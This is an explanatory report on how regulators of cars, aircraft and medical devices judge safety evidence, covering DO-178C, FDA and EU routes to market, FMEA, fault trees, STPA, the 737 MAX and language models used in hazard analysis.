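Suppose a program opens the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the runway, only if the pilot has pulled a lever and the wheels are on the ground. One test with both conditions true runs the statement that opens them, which satisfies Level C. Level B also needs a test in which they stay closed. Level A needs three tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself: one with both conditions true, one with only the lever pulled and one with only the wheels on the ground.

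DO-178C requires engineers to derive their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests run. Code that the tests don't run indicates either a missing test or a function that nobody specified. Measuring coverage therefore checks the requirements and the tests as well as the code.

### The DO-178C document set

The standard describes 22 kinds of "life-cycle data". They include plans, coding standards, requirements, design descriptions, source code, test procedures and results, problem reports, and records of version control and quality assurance. Trace data link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A developer of Level A software must be able to follow these links in both directions.

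The authority does not have to receive all of this. DO-178C sets a minimum of three documents for submission:

- the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which states the proposed level and how the developer will meet the objectives
- the Software Configuration Index, which identifies the exact version and the files that make it up
- the Software Accomplishment Summary, which reports what the developer did, any departures from the plan and any known problems.

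The developer must keep the rest available for inspection. The FAA typically conducts reviews after planning, during development, during verification and at the end. It delegates much of the checking to approved specialists, some of whom work for the manufacturer.

An unmet objective or a serious open problem can delay the certificate. Disagreements with the authority can arise as early as the plan, when they are easiest to resolve. If the authority rejects the proposed level after the code is finished, the developer may have to go back and do reviews and tests that it had left out. Whether or not this rigour makes software safer, it gives the authority a detailed account of how the developer reached its result.

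### Machine learning in aircraft

DO-178C is poorly suited to neural networks. The code that runs a network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so a single image may exercise nearly every statement. An engineer could report full statement coverage and still know almost nothing about which objects the network recognises. Traceability also fails because nobody can link a learned number to a requirement.

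EASA has so far responded by asking for evidence about the learning process. Its March 2024 concept paper covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, but leaves more autonomous systems for later. The paper adds a sequence of "learning assurance" steps to conventional development. A developer defines the operating conditions, shows that the data represent them, records how it trained and chose the model, and tests the model on separate data. The developer must then verify the version that will run on the aircraft's computer, because converting a model to different hardware can change its results.

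The concept paper is guidance and has no legal force. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications in a consultation document, NPA 2025-07. Until such rules take effect, an applicant has to agree with the authority on suitable evidence for each project, so early discussion is even more important than it is for conventional software.

Industry groups have been writing a companion standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It sets out a development process for machine-learning components whose training ends before they enter service, so it excludes systems that keep learning in flight. The standard was still an unpublished draft at the end of 2025. After publication, EASA and the FAA would still have to decide whether to recognise it, as they did with DO-178C, so publication alone would not settle what evidence is enough.

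### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most moderate- and high-risk medical devices before they are sold. The evidence it asks for depends largely on the route to market. Most AI-enabled devices use the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate.

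The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness, and the data must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. For example, the manufacturer of a program that marks possible collapsed lungs on chest X-rays might use as its predicate an earlier program with the same purpose, then compare the new program's results on stored X-rays with the readings of several radiologists.

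This evidence is comparative, so it is only as reassuring as the predicate. The FDA can ask for more data, or it can block this route by finding the device not equivalent. For a new kind of device with low or moderate risk, the manufacturer can use the "De Novo" route instead. High-risk devices generally need premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, usually including clinical trials.

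The FDA's 2023 software guidance recommends submitting a description of the product, a risk management file, requirements, an architecture diagram, test reports and a list of unresolved faults. If a failure could cause death or serious injury, the agency expects more, including detailed design specifications. Draft guidance from January 2025 adds material specific to AI, such as the origin of the training and test data and the model's performance in different groups of patients. Unlike an aircraft authority, the FDA receives most of this in the application. It can also inspect the manufacturer's quality system, which since February 2026 has had to follow the international standard ISO 13485.

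### Change control plans

A manufacturer normally needs new clearance or approval for a change that could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of its medical device. Retraining a model to improve it could therefore require a new application each time. To avoid this, Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews with the original application. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

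The FDA's guidance, last updated in August 2025, divides the plan into three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second is a protocol that says how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls those risks.

The manufacturer of the X-ray program might plan to retrain it on images from two more brands of scanner. The protocol could require the new version to detect at least 95% of collapsed lungs in a set of images reserved for testing, with no loss of accuracy on the original scanners. If the new version detected only 93%, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan. The manufacturer also could not use the plan to add lung cancer detection, because that would change the device's intended use.

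Under the plan, the FDA approves a test and a threshold before the evidence exists, so its confidence in each later version depends on the quality of that test. Reusing the same reserved images for every version would weaken the test. The law also limits how far changes can accumulate from one device to the next. A later applicant who compares a new device with this one may use as the predicate only the version that the FDA cleared or approved, before any changes under the plan.

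### Medical devices in the EU and England

In the EU, the reviewer is usually a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices. Manufacturers can declare conformity themselves for most devices in the lowest class, but software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally belongs to a higher one. According to a Council of the EU document on a proposed revision of the rules, there are 51 notified bodies under the main device regulation. There were very few when the regulation took effect in 2021, which caused bottlenecks. A shortage of assessors can delay a product even when the evidence for it is strong.

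The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines its technical documentation, in full for the highest-risk devices and by sampling for many others. The documentation must include a clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer gathers and appraises clinical data on the device. For software, EU guidance divides this evaluation into three questions. For the X-ray program, they are whether the signs it looks for indicate a collapsed lung, whether it detects them accurately, and whether its results are useful for the intended patients and clinicians.

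A clinical evaluation may draw on published studies or on data about an equivalent device instead of a new trial. To use another device's data, the manufacturer must demonstrate that the two devices are technically, biologically and clinically equivalent, and must have adequate access to that data. If the notified body finds the clinical evidence insufficient, it can refuse the certificate, and the manufacturer cannot apply the CE mark it needs to sell the device.

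The EU's AI Act will add requirements for many of these products, including rules on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, but they will not apply to medical devices before August 2027. Under a provision similar to the American change plan, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer specified it in advance and the original assessment covered it.

In England, the standard DCB0129 also requires manufacturers of health software for the National Health Service to keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case report. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training, oversees the work. A companion standard, DCB0160, requires the hospital or other organisation that deploys the software to do the same for its own setting. The same program may carry different risks in a hospital where a radiologist reads every image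 within an hour and in one where images wait overnight.

The clinical safety case does not need a regulator's approval before sale. Its main reader is the organisation buying the software, which can refuse to deploy it. The case is in addition to the medical device rules, which also require manufacturers to report problems after release. In Great Britain, the government's *Vigilance reporting requirements* cover serious incidents, trends and corrective actions. A manufacturer may delegate the reporting but remains legally responsible for it.

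### The three industries compared

In the table below, "required" means the rules, or the usual route to approval, call for the artefact at least for higher-risk products. "Accepted" means a developer may offer it or only some products need it. The car column describes No. 185 because US federal rules require none of these artefacts for automated driving before sale. The aircraft column describes large airliners.

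| Artefact | Cars | Aircraft | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard or risk analysis | Required | Required | Required |
| Safety case | Required | Rarely used | Required for health software in England; rarely used elsewhere |
| Audited safety or quality system | Required | Required | Required |
| Records tracing requirements to code and tests | Accepted | Required | Required, usually in less detail |
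| Tests of the finished product | Required | Required | Required |
| Simulation | Required | Accepted | Accepted |
| Coverage measurements | Required, for driving situations | Required, for code at Levels A to C | Accepted, as results by patient group |
| Mathematical proof | Rarely used | Accepted | Rarely used |
| Clinical data or trials with users | Accepted | Required, as evaluation by pilots | Required in the EU; depends on the route in the US |
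| Field data from earlier versions | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Monitoring and reports after release | Required | Required | Required |
| On-board data recorder | Required | Required | Rarely used |
| Pre-approved plan for changes | Rarely used | Rarely used | Accepted in the US |

The industries agree on hazard analysis, testing and reporting after release. Their differences depend more on what each industry can find out before release, and how much that costs, than on how dangerous the products are.

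Rare failures appear sooner in larger fleets. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) cites a forecast of up to three million robotaxis by 2035. If each drove for ten hours a day, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per hour would occur about once every 33 days. Among 25,000 airliners flying eight hours a day, the same failure would occur about once every 14 years. A few months of monitoring can therefore reveal much more about a large fleet of cars than about airliners, which helps explain why monitoring is central to No. 185. For aircraft, the authority needs most of its evidence before the first passenger flight, because an unsafe design could fly for years before the fault appeared.

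Trials are also harder to run in some industries than in others. A medical developer can often test an image-reading program on thousands of stored scans without exposing a patient to it, and clinical research has established ways to recruit patients and measure outcomes. A car manufacturer cannot ethically stage real collisions with pedestrians, and ordinary driving produces few dangerous situations, so the manufacturer has to simulate them. Flight tests are expensive and can cover only a tiny part of a billion flight hours, which is partly why aviation relies on analysis and detailed development records.

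Software updates are difficult for all three regulatory systems, especially when the software is learned. DO-178C suits programs that rarely change, because the developer must analyse the effects of every change and repeat the affected checks. A car manufacturer may want to release new software every few weeks. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed to the UN group on AI an audited "AI management system" that would remove the need to re-approve every model update. The FDA's change plans serve a similar purpose but permit only named changes, with named tests, for one product. The Dutch proposal would rely more on the company's processes, so it would be more flexible but give the authority less evidence about any particular update.

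A trained operator changes what a manufacturer must show about the product itself. Airline pilots train on each type of aircraft and rehearse failures in simulators, so a safety assessment can count their response as a safeguard if there is evidence that they can manage it. A radiologist can reject a mark that software puts on an X-ray, but the manufacturer still has to consider whether a busy radiologist would. A driverless car has no such person on board. Cars that may hand control back to a driver fall in between, because that driver is an ordinary member of the public who may have been watching a film. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group proposed amending the new UN rules so that the system could treat such a driver as ready only if they could physically reach the controls and had responded appropriately to the handover.

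## Hazard analyses and design documents

Regulators of cars, aircraft and medical devices all require a hazard analysis, and researchers mention it more often than any other type of evidence. Engineers usually start it before they have settled the design, because the results determine which safeguards the product needs. They can work up from the failure of a single part, as in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA); down from an accident they want to prevent, as in fault tree analysis; or outwards from the commands that control the system, as in System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

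### Failure mode and effects analysis

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part of a system or step of a process could fail. For each failure mode, they record the causes, the effects and any existing check that would catch it. Many teams then score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, and multiply the scores to get a risk priority number. The artefact is a worksheet with a row for each failure mode, which includes its scores and the action the team recommends.

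*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from software that plans radiotherapy. Experts scored a skipped quality check 8 for severity, 5 for likelihood and 9 for difficulty of detection. Multiplying these scores gives a risk priority number of 360. The experts rated staff not fully understanding the procedures or training as more severe (9) and more likely (8), but very easy to detect (1), so its risk priority number was only 72. With a detection score of 5, it would have tied with the skipped check. Disagreement about a single score can therefore change which failures a team tackles first.

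### Fault tree analysis

An FMEA usually considers failures one at a time, so it can overlook dangerous combinations. Fault tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, is better suited to finding them. Engineers choose an unwanted "top event" and work backwards through its possible causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough. The tree ends in basic events, which can include human and software errors as well as broken hardware, according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely et al., 2002).

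Suppose a driverless car has a camera and a radar, and either is enough to detect a pedestrian. The top event is that the car does not brake for a pedestrian, which happens if the brakes fail or if both sensors fail. On any one trip, each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and the brakes have a 1 in a million chance. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million. Adding the chance that the brakes fail gives about 2 in a million.

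Engineers call the smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event minimal cut sets. This tree has two, failure of the brakes alone and failure of both the camera and the radar. Reliabilityweb's *Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analysis Based on Method of Cut Sets* describes the same calculation in general terms, with an AND gate joining the events in each cut set and an OR gate joining the cut sets.

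Now suppose both sensors use the same power supply, and its failure accounts for 5% of each sensor's failures. In the beta factor model, one of several that PTC's *Common Cause Analysis* lists, this 5% is the beta factor. Engineers replace each sensor's basic event with an OR gate whose inputs are the sensor's own failure and the power supply failure. The chance that both sensors fail independently falls slightly, to 0.00095 × 0.00095, but the power supply adds 0.00005 to the chance that both fail.

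| Cause of the top event | Chance per million trips, independent sensors | Chance per million trips, shared power supply |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes fail | 1 | 1 |
| Camera and radar fail separately | 1 | 0.9 |
| Shared power supply fails | None | 50 |
| Total | 2 | 51.9 |

The shared cause makes the top event about 26 times as likely. A third sensor on the same power supply would reduce the total only to 51.0 in a million, whereas giving the radar its own supply would bring it back to about 2. The result also depends heavily on the 5% beta factor, which engineers often have to estimate from similar equipment. With a beta factor of 1% the total would be 12 in a million, and with 10% it would be 102.

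An assessor therefore needs to see the fault tree, the source of each probability, and the reasons for treating failures as independent. Some problems are visible without any numbers. For example, the shared power supply is a cut set with only one event, so in an airliner this design would break the rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

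Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed STPA for accidents that fault trees and FMEAs tend to miss. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) argues that parts can interact unsafely even when none has failed and each meets its requirements. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) divides the method into four steps: define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that could lead to them.

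For an emergency braking system like SMIRK, the control structure is a diagram of the driver, the software, the brakes and the sensors, with arrows for commands and feedback. The engineers then consider how each command could be unsafe. A command to brake at full power could be unsafe in four ways:

- The software does not give it when a pedestrian is in the road.
- The software gives it when the road is clear, which is SMIRK's "ghost braking".
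- The software gives it too late for the car to stop.
- The software cancels it before the car has stopped.

The last step is to explain how each of these could happen. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose computer turned off its thrusters in mid-air. Leveson and Thomas describe the same problem in the Mars Polar Lander. Its legs vibrated as they unfolded, the sensors registered the vibration as a touchdown, and the software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The vibration was expected, but nobody had included it in the software requirements. An FMEA of the leg sensor might have missed it because the sensor was not broken.

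An STPA produces a diagram of the control structure, a table of unsafe control actions, a set of loss scenarios and a set of constraints, such as "the software must not shut down the engines before landing". Engineers can turn these constraints into design requirements.

### Linking hazards to safeguards and tests

A hazard analysis is of little use if nobody acts on it. Requirements state what the system must do about each hazard, and the architecture description shows which part of the system does it. Traceability records link the requirement and that part of the system to the hazard and to the test of the safeguard. The table shows a simplified trace for SMIRK.

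| Hazard | Requirement | Part of the design | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Miss at most 7% within 50 metres | Neural network and anomaly detector | 3.2% missed |
| Ghost braking | Do not brake for other objects | Anomaly detector | False detections cut from 330 to 23 |
| Missed pedestrian who is partly hidden | No separate limit | Neural network and anomaly detector | 22% missed |

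An assessor can read the trace from left to right to look for hazards that have no safeguard or test. Reading it from right to left can expose a missing requirement, such as a limit for partly hidden pedestrians. The records also show what to reconsider after a change. If the developers replace the anomaly detector, for example, they need to reconsider both missed pedestrians and ghost braking.

Keeping the links up to date is laborious. In the interview study *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), AI teams appeared to track hazards in spreadsheets, and one interviewee complained that such tools made detailed tracing difficult. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes that a language model suggest the links and an engineer check them. The check matters because a false link can make an untested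 safeguard look tested. Even a correct link shows only that a test exists, so the assessor still has to read the test report.

### Harm without a fault

Software that opens an aircraft's thrust reversers only when the wheels are on the ground can pass every coverage test and still contribute to an accident. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012. The switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the reversers stayed closed. The pilots, who expected the reversers to open, applied high engine power to stop sooner, which pushed the aircraft forwards into a highway embankment.

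Perception models routinely create this problem. An engineer could add "network misses the pedestrian" to a fault tree, but would struggle to give it a probability. SMIRK missed partly hidden pedestrians far more often than other pedestrians, so the probability depends on how often a car passes people behind parked vans. Heavy rain can also weaken a camera and a laser scanner at the same time, which makes it a shared cause even though neither sensor is broken.

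ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases for road vehicles under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It treats harm as the result of a weakness in the system, either a gap in the specification or a limit on performance, combined with a triggering condition in the surroundings. For SMIRK, the weakness could be poor recognition of partly hidden people, and the triggering condition could be a row of parked vans. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver relying on the system in fog.

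The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers look for triggering conditions in analyses, accident records and test drives, and each discovery turns an unknown hazardous scenario into a known one. They can then improve the sensors or training data, make the car slow down beside parked vehicles, or exclude the scenario from the operational design domain. Afterwards they test the known scenarios again.

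To address hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified, developers set a target for the remaining risk, then gather evidence that the system meets it. For instance, they may drive in varied conditions that they did not choose for known difficulties. They keep looking for these scenarios after release. The file should contain the triggering conditions, the changes made in response, the targets and the test results. Unlike an FMEA worksheet, it should also include an argument about the risk from unidentified scenarios.

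### Comparing the methods

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. However, they have a stake in the method and refer readers only to workshop presentations for details.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared the three methods more systematically. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used every method once, each time on a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision warning system). The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis. The researchers then counted the software safety requirements each group reported and sorted them by type.

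| Method | Average share of all requirements reported | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA produced the most requirements but took the longest, which does not fit the claim that it costs much less. The STPA groups reported about 10% more requirements per minute than the FMEA groups.

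The first measure, which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call "recall", is a share of what the groups reported, and there was no independent list of real hazards to compare it with. A group could raise its score by reporting more requirements, whether or not they were useful. Counting requirements also puts fault trees at a disadvantage, because a fault tree analyst starts with one known hazard and looks for its causes. With only nine group results, all from students, the experiment gives modest support for using STPA on software, but it does not show how many hazards any of the methods misses.

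### Whether two teams find the same hazards

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, examined the FMEAs that two British hospital teams had each carried out on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams described the process in similar steps and listed 50 failures each, but only 17 appeared on both lists. Their risk scores also differed markedly. Both teams missed failures that other health professionals identified, including the kind that staff most often reported in practice.

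The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed, using a method ecologists apply to animal populations. If the teams worked independently and every failure was equally easy to find, the total would be about 50 × 50 ÷ 17, or 147. Together the two lists contain 83 different failures, so about 64 would be on neither. The number missed could be higher, because both teams probably found the obvious failures, which inflates the overlap. It could be lower if they described the same failure in different ways.

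STPA has a similar weakness. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that analysts may draw the control structure differently, which affects the rest of the analysis. The paper offers modelling steps and a minimum set of items to consider, but does not test whether separate analysts using them reach the same results.

Agreement can look much better when people review an existing analysis. In *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), pairs of safety engineers independently reviewed 3,000 hazard cases from the car industry and agreed on about 90% of the entries. But both engineers in each pair saw the same cases, so their agreement is weak evidence that the original analysts had found every hazard. A developer who wants to find omissions would do better to ask a second team to do its own analysis from scratch.

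### Analyses drafted by language models

Language models can suggest failures that expert analysts have missed. Nair, Court and colleagues asked four models to suggest failures in radiotherapy software that experts had already analysed in two studies, which found 68 and 290 failures. The models produced 190 suggestions, of which 79 remained after the team removed duplicates, irrelevant ideas and failures from the earlier studies. Most of the 79 were minor, but three exceeded the threshold for high risk. All three could happen because staff were unclear about who was responsible for a check.

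The models were much worse at ranking these failures. Their average risk priority number was 110, compared with 36 from the experts. They scored 0.53 on a measure of how often their ranking agreed with the experts', where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Wu and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested nine models on hazards from unintended acceleration. Car engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid it, then look up the integrity level in a table. In one case, a car was slowing from 40 km/h with a pedestrian or cyclist 33 metres ahead. The experts thought the driver could easily avoid a collision and reached level B, but a model thought the situation was hard to control and reached D, the highest level.

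The best score for integrity levels was 0.261 out of 1, on a measure that gives rare levels the same weight as common ones. A few fixed rules scored 0.171, higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to write out their reasoning made one dangerous error more common. The share of hazards that needed an integrity level but did not receive one rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. The test used models that predate the current generation and covered only one type of malfunction, so the figures may not hold for newer models or other hazards.

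Drafts by language models can also look better than they are, and an assessor who skims one could easily mistake poor work for competent work. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested four older models on HAZOP, a method for industrial plants in which engineers consider deviations such as too much or too little flow. The models' worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's, but only 19% to 37% of their accident scenarios were valid.

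The quality of the analysis also depends on how people use the model. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), a single exchange with ChatGPT missed some of the unsafe control actions that human analysts had found, while repeated exchanges found all of them and more. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI analysis tool and identifies hazards including an unlogged model call and a report that goes out with unresolved errors. A developer who uses such a tool should therefore record the model version, the prompts and the engineer's corrections.

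A hazard analysis is good evidence that the developers considered the hazards it lists, especially if each leads to a safeguard and a test. It cannot establish that they missed none, as the 79 additional failures and the small overlap between the hospital teams' analyses indicate. But a second independent analysis that finds little new makes a serious omission less likely.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

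An accident can also result from a hazard that engineers listed but misjudged. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both, a faulty sensor gave too high a reading for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. This activated MCAS, an automatic function that pushed the nose down.

In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed Boeing's analysis. Boeing had rated unintended MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, two grades below "catastrophic". The rating assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, and follow a procedure they had memorised. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions.

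Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator by moving the aircraft's stabiliser as MCAS would. But it did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the pilots in the test did not experience the warnings that the false reading set off on the accident flights. These included a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB found that Boeing had not considered, in either its analysis or its simulator tests, how these warnings together might affect the pilots.

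On the first accident flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the pilots did not fully counter the last few movements. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault, switched off the automatic movement and landed safely. Some pilots could therefore respond as Boeing expected, but the analysis relied on all pilots doing so promptly.

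A fault tree might join "MCAS activates wrongly" and "pilots do not respond in time" with an AND gate. Multiplying their probabilities would be a mistake, because one sensor fault both caused the activation and made a prompt response less likely. The fault was a shared cause, like the power supply in the earlier example.

The rating also determined which safety requirements the systems supporting MCAS had to meet. An assessor could have checked every link from the hazard to a requirement and a test and found them all correct for a "major" hazard. Boeing reconsidered the rating in 2016, when it extended MCAS to lower speeds, but kept it after more simulator sessions.

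The NTSB recommended that manufacturers who rely on pilots to respond promptly to a failure consider every alert that could accompany it. It also urged the FAA to develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots. A joint FAA-industry study had already concluded in 2002 that the existing methods for assessing human error were not "very satisfactory".

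## Process records and staff competence

A hazard analysis sets the integrity level of each part of a system, and that level determines how much of their work the developers must document and who must check it. These documents are process evidence.

### The main kinds of record

| Artefact | Contents | Doubt it helps to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | Activities, methods, tools and responsibilities, agreed before the work starts | The team may have chosen its checks to suit the results |
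| Review and audit records | Who examined what, what they found and how the authors corrected it | Only the author may have looked at the document |
| Configuration log | The exact version of every file and the approval for each change | The tested version may differ from the one on sale |
| Tool qualification file | Evidence that a software tool works correctly for its task | A faulty tool may have introduced an error or hidden one |
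| Competence file | Each person's training, experience and assessed ability for the role | The people making the judgements may not have been able to |

A configuration log matters most when small changes have large effects. SMIRK missed about 18 times as many pedestrians with its anomaly detector on, so an assessor needs to know whether the detector was on during a test. Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* gives careless version control as an example of a problem that undermines a test result without contradicting it, since developers may have tested the wrong version or compared its output with the wrong expected results.

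Under DO-178C, developers must qualify a tool if they rely on its output without checking it. A program that generates code needs more evidence than one that checks test results, because a faulty generator can put an error into the aircraft's software, whereas a faulty checker can only miss one.

The standards differ more on competence. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, requires organisations to document that their staff are competent, but DO-178C does not cover staff qualifications. A useful competence file relates a person's experience to the judgements they made on the project. A certificate in fault tree analysis, for example, is little reason to trust someone's choice of test images for a pedestrian detector.

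Checking these records against a standard is itself error-prone. Castellanos Ardila and Gallina's *A Personal Opinion Survey on Process Compliance Checking in the Safety Context* surveyed 15 practitioners in early 2020, most of them in consultancy. They usually reused plans from earlier projects and compared them with the standard one requirement at a time. They rated the risk of missing a requirement as a very important problem, and some complained that assessors interpreted the same requirement differently. Two thirds said they would use the researchers' automated checking method. Such a tool could detect a missing review record, but not whether the reviewers had read the document carefully.

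### How the integrity level changes the work

Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, worked through what each level of DO-178C adds.

At Level D, developers must meet only two planning objectives but all the configuration management objectives. The level affects how strictly they must control each document. Level C adds five planning objectives and checks of the detailed requirements, the software architecture and the source code.

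The main change at Level B is that an independent person must do twelve checks that the developers could previously do themselves. One new measure of test coverage also needs an independent person. Level A adds more independent checks and more thorough tests, but Holloway and Graydon classify every difference between Levels B and A as a matter of confidence in the same basic claims about the software.

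Under DO-178C, an independent checker is usually just someone other than the person who produced the item, and both can work for the same company. For cars, ISO 26262 is stricter about the final safety assessment. At level C, the assessor must not report to the same immediate manager as the development team. At level D, the assessor must be independent of the development team's department in management, resources and authority to release the product. IEC 61508 expects an assessor from a separate organisation at its highest level. Independence removes a motive for overlooking problems but does not give assessors the knowledge to notice them, so they need competence files too.

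IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 also recommend techniques according to the integrity level. Graydon explains that under IEC 61508, developers must use each "highly recommended" technique or justify to the assessor why they did not. A mailing-list discussion, *What do we know about software reliability?*, describes a related rating, "systematic capability", which sets the highest integrity level at which developers may use a component. Using more of the listed techniques allows a higher rating, so a component can qualify for a demanding use without anyone having measured how often it fails.

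### Records for learned components

Nobody can trace a neural network's learned parameters to requirements, so developers document the data, training and choice of model that produced its behaviour.

AMLAS, the York method that SMIRK's developers followed, has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. In the data stage, developers write requirements for the data's relevance to the intended setting, completeness, accuracy and balance. They justify these requirements in a report and keep a log of how they collected, processed and labelled the data. They divide the data into separate sets for training, their own tests and final verification.

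In the learning stage, developers keep a model development log, which should include the alternatives they rejected and why. For example, a larger network might miss fewer pedestrians but take 50 milliseconds longer to process each image. At 70 km/h, the car would travel almost another metre before it could start to brake. Without a record of this trade-off, a later engineer might switch to the larger network to improve detection, unaware of the delay.

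AMLAS covers only the learned component. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) provides the corresponding method for the whole system. Developers define where the system will operate, identify hazardous scenarios and write a "safe operating concept", which specifies how the system must behave to control those scenarios. They then derive safety requirements for each level of the design. The requirements for a learned component become the starting point for AMLAS.

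SACE also marks where a safety case needs a separate argument for confidence in an artefact. For example, a list of hazardous scenarios needs an argument that it is complete. The method covers only work before deployment and assumes someone has already defined "sufficiently safe".

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in cars. The specification treats a dataset as a product with its own life cycle. Developers specify, design, build, verify, validate and maintain it. They also do a safety analysis of how missing cases or wrong labels could contribute to a hazard.

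Aviation authorities ask for similar records. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA expects developers to be able to trace each version of a model back through its training runs to the raw data. Developers must qualify their training software if they want credit for a reliable training process, but EASA prefers them to rely on checks of the finished model. EASA will not initially accept learned components at Levels A or B.

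The FAA has started with individual projects. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, and chose a Level D function so that it and the FAA could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence. It submitted descriptions of the network and its operating conditions, the collection and preparation of the data, the training tools and settings, and the test results. The FAA agreed to a way of showing compliance based on this material. Because the pilot can ignore a poor recommendation, the agreement only weakly supports accepting the same records for a network that controls the aircraft.

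### From a hazard to a dataset record

SMIRK missed 22% of partly hidden pedestrians, but its developers had set no separate limit for them. The table shows what a manufacturer might keep on file if it wanted to correct this in a similar detector for real cars.

| Step | Entry in the hypothetical file |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car does not detect a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van |
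| Requirement for the detector | Miss at most 7% of partly hidden pedestrians within 50 metres |
| Requirement for the data | At least 15% of the pedestrians are between a quarter and three quarters hidden, behind at least six kinds of object |
| Justification | Accident reports and test drives, which indicate what hides pedestrians and how often |
| Data log | Place, date, weather and camera for each recording, with reasons for discarding any images |
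| Labelling record | Instructions to the annotators, their training and the results of a second check |
| Training log | Versions of the data and software, the settings and the resulting model |

An assessor can trace these entries back to the dataset's requirement or forward to the models trained on the data. If the log shows that every hidden pedestrian stood behind a van, the dataset fails its requirement even if it contains the right number of images. If engineers later find that the camera was out of focus one day, they can identify the models trained on that day's images.

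The labelling record also affects how far to trust the test result. Suppose the verification images contain 10,000 partly hidden pedestrians, but the annotators overlook 300 of them. The detector misses 600 of the 9,700 labelled pedestrians, or 6.2%, and appears to meet the 7% limit. The pedestrians the annotators overlooked are probably hard for the detector to detect too. If it missed all 300, its true miss rate would be 9%. A second group of annotators could reveal this problem, but rerunning the test would not.

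The 15% figure is a judgement about what the network needs, and only tests can show whether it was enough.

### The case for and against process evidence

Defenders of process evidence argue that software failures are hard to predict. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) gives the example of a program that handles 29 February incorrectly. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failing and then fail on 29 February 2020. Nobody could have predicted that failure from the program's record. On this view, the best available reason for confidence is that competent people wrote clear requirements, checked each step and corrected the errors they found.

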